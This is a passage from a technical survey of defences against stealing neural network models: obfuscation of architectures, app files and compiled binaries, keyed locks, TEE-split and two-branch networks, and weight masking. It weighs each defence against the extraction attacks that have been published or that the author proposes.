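To make the disguise harder to learn, Ahmadi and colleagues proposed ReDLock, which flips a coin at every layer for each of three edits: branching, skipping and deepening. It makes 20 versions and keeps the one the conventional attack misreads most. The translator reduced ReDLock's error rate only from 0.74 to 0.6 on the random networks, and to 0.64 on the standard ones. The disguised networks took about twice as long to run as the originals. Random choices clearly help, but the drop, though small, suggests that the translator still learned something about the edits.

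*DNN-Alias* (2023) uses similar edits to make the traces of all layers look alike, which makes it harder for the predictor to tell the layers apart. It again uses an evolutionary search to keep the result within a latency budget. In tests on 700 random networks, leading side-channel attacks could not accurately recover the original designs.

### Disguising the file inside an app

A phone app exposes the model file, where padded zeros would fool nobody. Zhou and colleagues therefore designed ModelObfuscator to change both the TFLite file and the software library that runs it. The file contains false or missing information, and the modified library performs the correct computation anyway. The tool makes five changes:

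- **Renaming** gives each layer a random type name. Ten test models had 510 layers but only 50 type labels between them; afterwards every layer had its own.
- **Parameter encapsulation** moves the weights from the model file into compiled code in the library.
- **Neural structure obfuscation** replaces the layers' output sizes in the file with false ones.
- **Shortcut injection** adds connections that the library ignores.
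- **Extra-layer injection** adds layers whose results the library ignores.

The disguised models gave exactly the same outputs as the originals on 1,000 random inputs. With 20 false shortcuts and 20 false layers, they took about 1% longer to run and used about 20% more memory. The larger drawback is storage, which matters for an app that people download over a mobile connection. The library grew by between 8.7 and 126.1 MB because each renamed layer needs its own code. The model file shrank, but the total still grew by between 3.2 and 59.8 MB.

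Before the changes, three conversion tools could each convert at least nine of the ten models to another format. Afterwards they could convert none, even when Zhou and colleagues applied only one of the five changes. This is weak evidence of security, because a standard tool fails on any layer it does not recognise. A more demanding attack looks for a model's closest public relative by comparing its structure and weights with those of published models. This attack succeeded for eight of the ten original models and for none with all five changes. Moving the weights out of the file cut the number to two by itself, while each of the other changes alone left it at eight.

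Everything a thief needs is still on the phone, since the library has to perform the real computation. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that someone could reverse-engineer the library, but they expected this to take a lot of manual work and recommended scrambling its code too. *DynaMO* (2024) presented an attack that instruments the running program to extract information from models protected by existing disguises. It also proposed coupling the disguised operations with one another, which makes the process more random without changing the model's answers. A prototype of this defense resisted the attack and the standard parsing tools.

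### Disguising compiled networks

Some owners compile the network into a stand-alone program, or binary, that contains no model file. General tools for scrambling programs give these binaries little protection. In *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (2025), Zhong, Wu and colleagues applied four such tools to six networks and still recovered the type and dimensions of 98.5% of the compiled operations.

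Their attack works because compiled networks are unusually regular. The compiler normally puts each major operation in its own function, and almost any input runs all the code. The attacker calls one function with random numbers, records the instructions, and traces the first output value back to the inputs that produced it. For a small convolution, this might give

out[0] = in[0]·w[0] + in[1]·w[1] + in[3]·w[2] + in[4]·w[3].

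The four weights form a 2 × 2 kernel, and the jump from input 1 to input 3 shows that the picture is three pixels wide. The other outputs all follow the same pattern, so this one formula is enough to identify the whole operation.

Zhong and colleagues built NeuroShield to break this regularity. First, it merges several operations into one function, so the formula describes a mixture of them. Second, it adds false operations behind conditions on a neuron's value. Suppose a neuron always stays between 1.5 and 2.5 on the training data. NeuroShield can send values below 1.5 to a false addition, values above 2.5 to a false convolution, and values in between to the real operation. An attacker's random numbers will often trigger a false operation. Third, it reorders the loops so that the program finishes its output values late, which forces the attacker to record many more instructions.

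After these changes, the attack recovered only one of 33 functions in three image networks. It recovered a larger share in three language models, 201 of 426 (47%), because their many cross-connections are hard to merge. The six programs ran 7.8 to 36.1% slower. The program for the language model that handles protein sequences tripled in size, the largest increase of the six.

Unlike the previous disguises, NeuroShield can change the network's answers. A legitimate input may push a neuron outside the range seen in training and trigger a false operation. The protein model had little training data, and its accuracy on new data fell from 89.31% to 85.96%. The other five models lost at most 0.46 percentage points. Zhong and colleagues recommend widening each range by about 50% to prevent such errors.

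The disguise also relies on attackers not having realistic inputs, because those would follow the true path. Zhong and colleagues argue that attackers rarely know how the owner prepares inputs. This is plausible for a binary taken from a server, but much less so for an app on the attacker's phone, because the app prepares inputs correctly every time it runs.

Reading the code has also become easier. *NeuroDeX* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to recognise the mathematics in decompiled code, and then rebuilds the network with its weights. This weakens any disguise that relies mainly on being tedious to analyse by hand. But *NeuroDeX* needs simple test inputs to reach all of the code, which NeuroShield prevents.

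### Locking a network with a keyed input

*Digital Passport* (Fan, Ng and Chan, 2019) proposed an early lock, a network that works properly only if the user supplies a secret "passport". Later versions compute some of the network's parameters from the passport, which requires special layers. *AUTHNET* (Cai, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) instead hides the lock in the existing layers. It assumes that the thief already has the model file but not the key.

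AuthNet starts with a trained image network and divides it at a middle layer, the gate layer. In VGG13, for example, the gate is the ninth of 17 layers. The owner then takes three steps:

1. Choose the neurons in the gate layer that respond most weakly to ordinary pictures. In VGG13, these "authentication bits" are 10 of the layer's 256 channels.
2. Compute a key that makes the chosen neurons respond strongly while leaving the others roughly as they were. The key consists of a mask and an offset, which change each picture according to the formula *keyed picture = mask × picture + offset*.
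3. Retrain the layers after the gate on keyed pictures with correct labels and on plain pictures with random labels.

The later layers learn to classify a picture only when the authentication bits are active. The architecture stays the same, and the key added less than 2% to the running time of most test networks.

| Network | Original accuracy | With key | Without key | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
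| LeNet | 98.66% | 98.38% | 15.62% | 10% |
| AlexNet | 88.02% | 85.58% | 34.84% | 10% |
| VGG13 | 87.87% | 86.95% | 23.03% | 10% |
| MobileNet-v3 | 86.69% | 88.11% | 26.02% | 10% |
| ResNet18 | 92.00% | 90.63% | 21.70% | 10% |
| ResNet50 | 76.74% | 74.54% | 13.98% | 1% |

Accuracy without the key is too low for most commercial uses but well above chance. ResNet50 chooses among a hundred classes, so guessing at random would give about 1%. At 13.98%, the locked network still reveals a good deal of what it learned.

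A thief can use that remaining structure to forge a key. Cai and colleagues froze the stolen network's weights and searched for a new mask and offset that produced correct answers on labelled pictures. With 5% of the training data, or 2,500 pictures, the forged key raised ResNet18's accuracy to 71.13%. With 2% of the data, ResNet50 reached 66.54%, eight percentage points below its accuracy with the real key. Cai and colleagues consider the remaining gap and the cost of more data enough to deter a thief. However, they did not measure how well the thief could do by training an ordinary public network on the same few pictures, which an owner would need to know to judge that claim.

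Other attacks were less successful. Adding a new final layer and training it on 20% of the data brought the locked ResNet18 to only 15.95% accuracy, compared with 59.48% for a version with a passport. Fine-tuning the stolen network on other datasets raised its accuracy on plain pictures from the original task to at most 48.74%. However, the fine-tuned networks performed well on their new tasks, with ResNet18 reaching 98.04% on a dataset of traffic signs and 79.85% on STL10. The lock therefore does not seem to stop a thief from reusing the weights for other tasks, although the experiment did not compare these results with training from scratch.

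A thief who can see pictures before and after the device applies the key can also recover the key easily. A black picture, whose pixels are all zero, becomes the offset. A white picture, whose pixels are all one, becomes the mask plus the offset, so subtracting the offset gives the mask. Cai and colleagues assume that the key is completely isolated, perhaps in a TEE, and leave the details outside their study. But keyed pictures must reach the network, so if the network runs in ordinary memory, a thief with device access can read them. To prevent this, the TEE would have to run at least the first layer as well. AuthNet is better suited to protecting a model file that leaks from a server or a backup, away from any device that holds the key.

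SwitchNet, another 2025 design, uses the layer structure to lock the model. The owner inserts confusion layers with switches, and a secret policy determines how to set them. The policy needs the same protection as AuthNet's key, because a thief who can observe an authorised run may be able to work out which layers matter.

### When an architecture is worth hiding

Many deployed models use published designs, and hiding one of these gains the owner little. In their own experiments, Ahmadi and colleagues used various networks to craft pictures that would fool a VGG-11. Pictures made with the design recovered by NeuroUnlock succeeded 75% of the time, but those made with a public ResNet-34 succeeded 88% of the time, so a thief didn't need to steal the architecture for this attack. Other public networks did worse, at 48% for Inception-V3 and 14% for GoogLeNet, but a thief can try several.

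An owner who has retrained a public network on private data should therefore protect the weights first. The matching attack on phone models also supports this, since moving the weights out of the file hindered it far more than any structural change alone.

Structural disguise makes more sense for a new design that took a lot of computing or expertise to find, especially if the thief cannot get the weights. The owner should choose the method by the likely route of theft, because NeurObfuscator's edits are visible in a model file, and false entries in a model file do not change what the chip computes. The owner should also assume that the thief has the disguising tool, and test the disguise by training a translator like NeuroUnlock on the tool's output and measuring how much of the real design it recovers. If only a random disguise survives that test, the owner should weigh the value of the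 secret against the slowdown, since the network may run at half its former speed.

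## Dividing the model into an exposed and a secure branch

On a device that a thief controls, AuthNet's key is safe only if a trusted execution environment (TEE) also runs some of the network. In 2020, Lin and colleagues proposed putting about half the network there. One branch of their bident network runs in ordinary memory, where a thief can copy it, and the other runs inside the TEE. The design works only if the exposed branch is of little use by itself. That depends on what the branch learns during training, and later designers have looked for ways to make it learn less.

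### How a bident network computes an answer

Both branches receive the same input, such as a picture, and process it without exchanging data. This saves time, because each transfer between ordinary memory and the TEE is slow. A merging layer inside the TEE then combines their results, and the final layer, also in the TEE, turns the combination into an answer. The owner has to choose the structure before training, because the two branches are trained together.

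The secure branch can be as large as the exposed one or smaller, which suits the TEE's limited memory and speed. The owner then chooses how to merge the results. Suppose the exposed branch outputs (4, 1) and the secure branch outputs (2, 3):

- Concatenation gives (4, 1, 2, 3), and the next layer's weights determine how much each number counts.
- Multiplication gives (8, 3).
- The maximum gives (4, 3).
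- The average gives (3, 2).

Lin and colleagues used the last three operations to give both branches influence over the answer, because an exposed branch that dominated would reveal too much. But none of the operations guarantees this. If the secure branch always outputs ones, multiplication returns the exposed branch's numbers unchanged. If the secure branch always outputs zeros, the maximum also returns the exposed branch's numbers unchanged, because ReLU outputs are never negative, and the average only halves them. With concatenation, the next layer can assign zero weight to the secure branch's numbers. Training optimizes only for correct answers, so it doesn't prevent the exposed branch from dominating.

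### The experiment on handwritten digits

Lin and colleagues tested the design on MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 handwritten digits. Their base network, a variant of the small convolutional network LeNet-5, reached 99% accuracy after 10 passes through the training data. They then built a bident network for each combination of branch size and merging operation. When a network began to memorise the training data, they removed layers or neurons.

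All eight versions reached at least 99%. The number of epochs they needed varied:

| Secure branch | Concatenation | Multiplication | Maximum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the exposed branch | 10 | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| Smaller | 27 | 18 | 25 | 12 |

Making the secure branch smaller increased training time with two of the operations and reduced it with the other two. Lin and colleagues considered the extra training acceptable because the owner does it only once, before release.

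Running time matters more to users, but the researchers estimated it from the number of layers instead of timing the networks. The branches can run at the same time, but the merging layer has to wait for the slower one, usually the one in the TEE. If that branch is as large as the base network, getting an answer takes about as long as running the whole base network in the TEE. The owner therefore saves time only by making the secure branch much smaller, but when Lin and colleagues removed more layers, accuracy fell below their target.

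### Why a branch is not like a share of a secret

The idea for bident networks came from secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that divides a secret into parts so that one part alone reveals nothing. In the additive version, the owner can split a number from 0 to 15 into two shares that add up to it modulo 16, as on a clock with 16 hours. To hide 7, the owner draws a random first share, say 12. The second share is 7 − 12 = −5, which is 11 on this clock. Anyone with both shares can add them to get 23, then subtract 16 to recover the 7.

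Someone who sees only the 12 learns nothing about the secret, however much computing power they have. If the secret were 0, the other share would be 4; if it were 1, the other share would be 5; and so on for every secret up to 15. Each possible secret matches exactly one second share, and because the owner drew the 12 at random, seeing it doesn't make any secret more likely.

The exposed branch of a bident network is not random, because training adjusts both branches to reduce errors in their joint answer. The exposed branch therefore also learns from the data and may classify well alone. Recovering the secret number means finding exactly 7, but a thief who wants a working classifier can train a replacement for the missing branch that doesn't have to resemble the original.

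Oliynyk and colleagues write that one branch and the output are not enough to reconstruct the other branch, or therefore the whole model. Lin and colleagues make a similar claim, but they did not measure how much the exposed branch reveals and left that to future work. The MNIST results are little evidence that the split protects the model, because the base network reached 99% without a second branch, so the task does not force the model to depend on both branches.

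An owner could apply real secret sharing to the weights of a single layer. One share is a random table A, and the other is B = W − A, where W is the table of weights. The two sides compute Ax and Bx separately for an input x, and the sum is Wx. However, applying the ReLU separately can give the wrong result. If one side has 5 and the other has −3, the correct result is ReLU(5 − 3) = 2, but separate ReLUs give 5 + 0 = 5. The two sides would therefore have to combine their results at every ReLU, which brings back the transfers that bident networks avoid. B is also as large as W, so the TEE would need as much memory as for the whole layer. Goten, a 2021 system, uses additive sharing to hide users' inputs from a cloud server and needs two TEEs.

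### Testing the exposed branch

An owner can find out how much the exposed branch gives away by attacking it:

1. Copy the exposed branch and add a new output layer with random weights.
2. Freeze the branch and train only the new layer on a little labelled data, such as 1% of the original training set.
3. Unfreeze the branch and continue training on the same data.
4. Compare the result with the same architecture trained from scratch on that data, and with a surrogate trained only on the full model's answers.

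The surrogate matters because bident networks do not stop theft by queries. Lin and colleagues recommend countering that by limiting the number of queries or watching for suspicious ones. Splitting a model can at most leave the thief with no better option than querying it. If the exposed branch helps the thief do better than that, the split has leaked information.

In *MirrorNet*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test on an ordinary split, where a TEE holds only the last layer. They trained LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, then replaced the final layer with a random one. Retrained on only 1% of the data, the network recovered its original accuracy within 20 epochs. LeNet-5 was an easy target, though, because it reaches only about 63% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

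Public models make the attack stronger. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang et al., 2024) reviewed 17 papers on dividing models between a TEE and a graphics chip, and attacked one design from each of five categories. The thief could download public pre-trained models and make fewer queries than 1% of the number of training examples. The resulting surrogates were 3.85 to 4.56 times as accurate as those of a thief who saw only the model's labels. With no protection, the figure was 4.57, so the weakest design gave almost no protection against theft. None of the five categories covers two-branch networks, so the figures don't apply to them directly, but they show how much a thief can learn from the part of a model that its designers thought was safe to expose.

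### MirrorNet: sending data only into the TEE

MirrorNet also uses two branches, but connects them after every layer. The exposed branch, or backbone, has the architecture of the network the owner wants to protect. The secure branch is a miniature copy of the backbone. For example, it may have one output channel in a layer where the backbone has 64.

After each backbone layer, the device sends one to four channels of that layer's output to the TEE. The secure branch adds them to its own intermediate result and passes the sum to its next layer. At the end, the TEE adds the two branches' class scores and returns only the winning label. No intermediate result leaves the TEE, so a thief cannot record a secure layer's inputs and outputs and train a substitute for it.

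The owner trains both branches together from random weights. Liu and colleagues expected this to leave the backbone inaccurate when used alone. On CIFAR-10, that depended heavily on how many channels the device sent to the TEE:

| Channels sent | VGG-7, full model | VGG-7, backbone alone | VGG-16, full model | VGG-16, backbone alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.2% | 91.0% | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 91.5% | 87.2% | 94.4% | 93.6% |
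| 3 | 91.2% | 80.8% | 94.5% | 92.0% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 73.3% | 94.7% | 86.1% |

With one channel, the backbone alone was nearly as accurate as the full model, so a thief could have copied it and ignored the TEE. Lin and colleagues did not test for this failure. Four channels widened the accuracy gap, but the gap was smaller for the larger network, and an accuracy of 86.1% would satisfy many thieves.

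Even the larger gaps may overstate the protection, because a backbone with low accuracy on its own may still compute good features and go wrong only in the last step. Suppose the backbone always scores "cat" three points too high, and the secure branch always subtracts those three points. Alone, the backbone would mistake many dogs for cats, but a thief could train a new output layer on a few labelled pictures, and it would learn to subtract the three points.

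Liu and colleagues argue that the thief would have to retrain the backbone from scratch. However, they do not report trying to add a new output layer to it, an attack they had used to criticise earlier designs.

The protection adds little running time for all but the smallest networks. On a Raspberry Pi 3, a small single-board computer, the four-channel version of VGG-7 took 724 milliseconds per picture, compared with 717 for the unprotected network, an increase of 0.99%. For VGG-16 the increase was 0.48%. LeNet-5 took 33% longer, because the fixed time needed to switch into the TEE is large relative to its running time of 8 milliseconds.

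### TBNet: pruning both branches

MirrorNet's backbone also exposes the original architecture. Four of its five designers addressed this in a second system, which Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *TBNet*, build from a network that is already trained:

1. Use the trained network as the exposed branch, and create a secure branch with the same architecture.
2. Train both together. The TEE adds each exposed layer's results to those of the matching secure layer, and the secure branch gives the final answer.
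3. Remove the least important 10% of channels from both branches, then retrain to recover the lost accuracy.
4. Repeat step 3 until accuracy falls by more than the owner allows, then return to the last acceptable version.
5. Restore the exposed branch to its state before the last round of pruning, so that the two architectures differ.

TBNet finds the unimportant channels using batch normalisation, which multiplies each channel by a learned weight. A channel with a small weight contributes little to the next layer. During training, a penalty pushes many of these weights towards zero. TBNet adds the weights of matching channels in the two branches. A channel with weights of 0.1 and 0.7 totals 0.8 and would probably stay, while one with 0.2 and 0.1 totals 0.3 and might be removed.

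The last step only partly hides the secure branch's architecture, because a thief who knows the method can assume that this branch resembles the exposed one with about a tenth of its channels removed.

Used directly, the exposed branch performs much worse than the full model:

| Dataset | Network | Original network | TBNet | Exposed branch alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | VGG18 | 91.29% | 90.72% | 69.80% |
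| CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | 92.27% | 91.68% | 10.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG18 | 67.41% | 68.37% | 42.64% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet20 | 71.03% | 69.49% | 20.29% |

The ResNet20 figures are so low partly because TBNet leaves the network's shortcut connections out of the exposed branch. A network would get exactly 10% accuracy by giving the same answer to every CIFAR-10 picture, so that score is a poor measure of how good the features are.

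Unlike MirrorNet's evaluation, this one includes retraining. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the exposed VGG18 on between 1% and 100% of the training data. With all the data, its accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 42.64% to 65.59%, less than three percentage points below the full model. They present the remaining gap as evidence of protection, but a thief who has all the training data has little need to steal the model, since the original VGG18 reached 67.41% with that data. The more useful comparison is between the exposed VGG18 fine-tuned on little data and the same network trained from scratch on that data.

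Liu and colleagues also removed the exposed branch and retrained the secure one by itself. It reached 87.57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for VGG18 and 89.41% for ResNet20, which is 3.15 and 2.27 points below TBNet. This suggests a simpler defence. An owner who can accept the lower accuracy could run only this compact network in the TEE, which would expose no weights and save the time spent on the other branch.

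TBNet's savings are also modest. Compared with running the whole original VGG18 in the TEE, it used up to 2.45 times less secure memory and cut the time per picture from 2.40 to 1.96 seconds. For ResNet20, the time fell from 3.74 to 3.27 seconds. MirrorNet's overheads are relative to an unprotected network, so they can't be compared with TBNet's figures.

### Exposing only what is already public

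Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, object to two-branch designs in general because the larger, exposed part still contains some of what the original model learned. Li and colleagues list the same limitation for MirrorNet. They trace the problem to training on private data before dividing the model, since the private information may then be anywhere in the weights. MirrorNet does not divide a finished model, but its backbone also learns from the private data.

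TEESlice reverses the order, dividing the model before training on the private data. The owner exposes a public pre-trained model as the backbone, keeps its weights fixed, and trains small private "slices" to adapt it to the task. Only the slices learn from the private data, and they run in the TEE. They start large enough to reach high accuracy, and the method then shrinks them as long as the loss of accuracy stays below a set limit. Li and colleagues report that the exposed backbone did not help their attacks, that accuracy did not measurably fall, and that the method needed about a tenth of the computation that full protection would otherwise require. They also applied it to language models using LoRA, which adapts a large model by training a small number of additional weights.

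The thief can copy the backbone, but it is already public. Its weights do not depend on the private data, so the exposed part is much more like a share of a secret. However, the owner needs a public model good enough to build on, and one may not exist for an unusual task or a new architecture.

Tsiatsikas and colleagues describe two related systems, GNNVault and FakeNN. GNNVault protects networks that process graphs, such as maps of who knows whom. Its backbone, trained on public data, runs in ordinary memory, and a "rectifier" in the TEE uses the private graph to correct the backbone's output. FakeNN limits how much its backbone can learn, so that only the small network in the TEE gives accurate answers. An owner who chooses FakeNN's approach still needs the exposed-branch test, because a weakened backbone may contain useful features.

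### MirageNet: dividing each kernel

MirageNet divides the individual kernels of a convolutional layer and has no second branch. It belongs with the methods that mask weights, but its aim is the same: to expose pieces that are useless without a small secret. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026), in *MirageNet*, write each kernel as

W = B + α₁P₁ + α₂P₂ + …,

where B is a "damaged" kernel, the P's are kernels that the whole layer shares, and the α's are secret coefficients. The graphics chip holds B and the P's, mixed with decoy kernels and in scrambled order. The TEE holds the coefficients and the correct order.

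If the original kernel is W = [3, 7, 2], the shared kernel is P = [2, 1, 4] and the coefficient is 0.5, then the damaged kernel is B = W − 0.5P = [2, 6.5, 0]. For the pixels (1, 2, 1), the graphics chip computes 15 with B and 8 with P. The TEE then computes 15 + 0.5 × 8 = 19, the same result as the original kernel. The results match because convolution is linear, so the split doesn't change the model's accuracy.

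Zheng and colleagues divide the accuracy of a surrogate built with the exposed weights by that of a surrogate trained only on the model's answers. The ratio was 2.6 for an unprotected model and 0.56 with MirageNet. A ratio below 1 means that the exposed weights misled the attack. A sensible thief would discard them and use queries alone, which brings the ratio back to 1, so 0.56 should not count as more protection than 1. They do not report how accurate the exposed weights are when used alone.

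The efficient version of the method also has a possible weakness. It saves computation by using the same coefficients for every kernel in a layer, so every damaged kernel is missing the same piece. Subtracting one damaged kernel from another cancels that piece and gives the exact difference between the two original kernels, except that the channels are in scrambled order. A thief who worked out the order would need only a handful of coefficients per layer, and could try to fit them using a few labelled pictures. Zheng and colleagues tested attacks that look for similarities with public models, detect decoys or fine-tune the weights, but they do not list this one.

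The defence reduces throughput to about 71% of the paper's baseline, which is an ordinary combination of TEE and graphics chip. An earlier masking method called GroupCover reduces it to 56%. The paper's abstract still contains a drafting note to replace its headline overhead figure, so these numbers may change.

### Model Rake: two models against a curious server

In split learning, several organisations train a model together without sharing their records. A bank and a shop, for example, may hold different facts about the same customers. Each runs its own "bottom model", which turns its facts into a list of numbers called an embedding. A central server combines the embeddings and makes the prediction. The server cannot read the bottom models, but it receives all their outputs. It could steal a bottom model by submitting records of its own, collecting the embeddings, and training a surrogate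 to reproduce them.

*Model Rake* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) gives each organisation two bottom models. A secret rule assigns each record permanently to one of them. During training, one penalty pushes the outputs of the two models apart, and another keeps each model's outputs close together. A server that trains a single surrogate on their mixed outputs must imitate two very different models at once.

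Suppose one model multiplies its input by 4 and the other by −2, and each handles half the records. The surrogate's best multiplier a is the one that minimises (a − 4)² + (a + 2)². This is 1, the average, which matches neither model. Zhang and colleagues prove the same result for linear models whose two sets of records have the same statistical spread. Real bottom models are not linear, so the proof is only a guide to how they behave.

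On Covertype, a dataset with seven classes of forest, the defence lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 78.99% to 36.87%, while legitimate accuracy hardly changed, from 80.41% to 80.34%. On three tasks with two classes, the surrogates scored between 48.66% and 53.63%, about as well as random guessing. Training took 7 to 10% longer. Removing the extra penalties but keeping the two bottom models raised the surrogate's accuracy on Covertype to 59.95%.

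Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack by a server operator who knows there are two models but not the rule that assigns records to them. The operator trained two surrogates and did no better on Covertype, at 33.32%, but reached 57 to 59% on two of the two-class tasks. A better attack may be to sort the embeddings into two groups and train one surrogate on each, since the penalties that separate the models also make their embeddings easy to tell apart. This attack might not need the secret rule, because each bottom model learned from a random half of the records, so a good copy of either one should work on new records. This attack is worth testing before adopting Model Rake.

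## Masking the weights that run on untrusted hardware

MirageNet's damaged kernels belong to a wider family of defences, which designers now apply mainly to language models on devices. The owner disguises each large table of weights. A fast chip, which the thief can observe, does the multiplication with the disguised table, and the trusted execution environment (TEE) corrects the result. Because the TEE is slow, removing the disguise, or mask, must take little computation. In 2025 and 2026, researchers recovered working models from behind every such mask they tested except one new design, which has so far been tested only against an attack built for its predecessors.

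### Why a fully random mask is useless

A transformer turns each word into a list of numbers and repeatedly multiplies these lists by tables of weights. *Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts these multiplications at about 66% of the computation, and small steps such as normalisation at less than 8%. The small steps run in the trusted execution environment (TEE), and the multiplications run on a graphics chip. Slalom introduced this split in 2018 to protect users' inputs, and later designers adapted it to protect weights.

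Let X be a layer's inputs, with one row per word, and W its weights. In the papers on masking, each column of W holds one neuron's incoming weights, so the layer computes XW. The simplest mask is a matrix R of random numbers. The graphics chip receives W + R and returns X(W + R), which equals XW + XR. The TEE then computes XR and subtracts it to get XW.

Suppose a word is represented by the numbers (2, 1) and two neurons have the weights (3, 4) and (4, −3). The correct outputs are 2·3 + 1·4 = 10 and 2·4 − 1·3 = 5. The owner adds the random columns (7, −2) and (−5, 9) to the weights, so the graphics chip receives (10, 2) and (−1, 6) and computes 22 and 4. The TEE calculates that the random columns contributed 12 and −1, and subtracts them to get 10 and 5.

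This mask is safe. If the numbers also wrapped around, as in additive secret sharing, the masked table would reveal nothing about W. But R is as large as W, so computing XR takes as many multiplications as computing XW, four in this example. The TEE might as well compute XW itself. It also cannot compute XR in advance, because X depends on what the user types. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the construction "self-defeating" for this reason.

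A practical mask therefore needs some regular structure that makes it cheap to remove, and that structure gives a thief something to exploit.

### Four cheap masks

Zhou and colleagues examined seven published schemes and found only four kinds of mask. The table shows one scheme of each kind and the work the TEE must do for a 768 × 768 layer. Without a mask, such a layer takes 589,824 multiplications per word. The times in the table are for 768 words on the researchers' prototype.

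| Mask | Scheme | Table the graphics chip sees | How the TEE recovers XW | TEE arithmetic per word | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | NNSplitter | W + S | Subtracts XS | One multiplication per changed weight | 7.4 ms |
| Low-rank | LoRO | W + ABᵀ | Subtracts (XA)Bᵀ | 3,072 multiplications at rank 2 | 5.9 ms |
| Column permutation | TransLinkGuard | WΠ | Restores the order of the outputs | None, only copying | 4.1 ms |
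| Column scaling | TSQP | WD | Divides each output by its column's factor | 768 divisions | 0.9 ms |

The graphics chip took only about 0.24 ms to do the multiplication itself. Masking takes less time than running the layer in the TEE, but removing the masks still takes longer than the multiplication they protect.

A sparse mask S consists almost entirely of zeros. NNSplitter changes about 0.002% of the weights, or around 12 in a 768 × 768 table, and keeps the true values in the TEE. It uses reinforcement learning to find the weights whose change does the most damage. According to *NNSplitter* (2023), the replacements stay within the normal range of the weights, so a thief cannot find them by looking for extreme values. But Zheng and colleagues report that the sorted weights of a trained network form a smooth curve and that the changed weights form clusters that break it, which may reveal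 them.

A low-rank mask changes every weight, but builds all the changes from a few patterns. For example, a rank-1 mask with the pattern A = (1, 2) and the multipliers B = (10, −20) adds (10, 20) to the first neuron's weights and (−20, −40) to the second's, which gives (13, 24) and (−16, −43). For the word (2, 1), the graphics chip returns 50 and −75. The TEE multiplies the word by the pattern once to get 4, applies the multipliers to get 40 and −80, and subtracts these to recover 10 and 5. This saves nothing with two neurons, but with 768 it cuts the number of multiplications in the TEE from 589,824 to 1,536. Xiong, Sun and colleagues had found a statistical weakness in earlier schemes, so *LoRO* masks every weight. They report that their method takes 1.49 times as long as the baseline, compared with 112 times for running the model in the TEE.

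*TransLinkGuard* (2024) shuffles the neurons in each layer with a different column permutation. A trusted execution environment (TEE) rearranges each layer's output into the order that the next layer expects, so a thief who runs the shuffled layers without the TEE gets nonsense. The paper claims that this protects a model as well as hiding all of it would, with negligible overhead.

Column scaling, written D, multiplies each neuron's weights by a secret factor. TSQP is designed for quantised networks, which store their weights as small integers with a scale, and it keeps the scale in the TEE. It also trains the owner's model to differ more from the public model it came from. Wang and colleagues note that too much difference makes the owner's model less accurate.

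### ArrowCloak and the common form

ArrowCloak, which Wang and colleagues proposed in the same paper, combines three of these masks. It takes a secret column v, made by mixing many of the layer's own columns, and replaces each column wᵢ with

pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv,

where pᵢ and qᵢ are secret numbers that differ from column to column. It then shuffles the columns. To undo the mask, the TEE computes Xv, a single number per word, and does a little scaling and reordering. On a machine with an Intel SGX processor, GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak, compared with 23.3 seconds entirely inside the TEE. Slalom, which leaves the weights unprotected, took 4.3 seconds.

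A designer might expect that stacking more masks makes a model safer. Zhou and colleagues proved that any affordable combination of the four, in any order and with any number of repetitions, can be rewritten as

(W + S + L)DΠ,

where L is a low-rank table. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one shuffle, and two scalings are equivalent to one scaling. Adding two low-rank tables gives another table of low rank, and scaling or shuffling the result does not raise its rank. ArrowCloak fits the form with S = 0, since pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv = pᵢ(wᵢ + (qᵢ/pᵢ)v), which means that every column of L is a multiple of v. An attack on the common form therefore threatens every scheme made from these parts, including ones that nobody has yet published.

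### What survives the masks

Most owners fine-tune a public model on private data. Fine-tuning barely changes the weights, so the thief can download the public model and get a close approximation of every unmasked column. The thief then lacks only the order, the scale and any added numbers.

The two neurons from the earlier example can serve as the public model. Fine-tuning moves their weights slightly, and the owner then scales the columns by 2 and 0.5 and swaps them:

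| | Left column | Right column |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | (3, 4) | (4, −3) |
| After fine-tuning | (3.1, 3.9) | (4.1, −2.8) |
| After scaling | (6.2, 7.8) | (2.05, −1.4) |
| After swapping | (2.05, −1.4) | (6.2, 7.8) |

If we draw each column as an arrow, scaling changes its length and swapping changes its place in the table, but neither changes its direction. The exposed column (2.05, −1.4) points 2.5° away from the public column (4, −3) and 87.5° away from (3, 4). The other exposed column is 1.6° away from (3, 4) and 88.4° away from (4, −3). The only sensible pairing reveals the secret order, leaving one unknown scale factor per column. A column's direction is the neuron's signature without the bias, so scaling and shuffling hide little that a thief who steals the model through queries would need.

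Real models have far more columns, but the matches are just as clear. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine distance, which is 0 for arrows that point the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles. The average distance from a fine-tuned column was 0.0006 to its public original, 0.80 to the next closest public column, and 0.995 to a random one. These distances correspond to angles of roughly 2°, 78° and 90°.

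Additive masks change each column's direction, but they leave other traces. A sparse mask leaves almost every weight unchanged, so the column's direction hardly changes. A low-rank mask changes every weight, but only in a few directions. In the rank-1 example, every column of the mask is a multiple of (1, 2), so twice its first number minus its second is always zero. Adding the mask therefore leaves this combination of the weights unchanged, and it equals 2 for both the owner's weights (3, 4) and the masked weights (13, 24). A column of 768 numbers behind a rank-2 mask has 766 independent combinations that stay the same, which is more than enough to recognise it. The thief has to find out which directions the mask uses, but these recur in every column, unlike the layer's own weights.

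An attacker cannot make the comparison with a public model if the owner trained the network from scratch and never released a related model. Wang and colleagues suggest that simpler masks may be adequate in that case. However, some of the weaknesses below do not depend on a public model.

### How much a thief recovers

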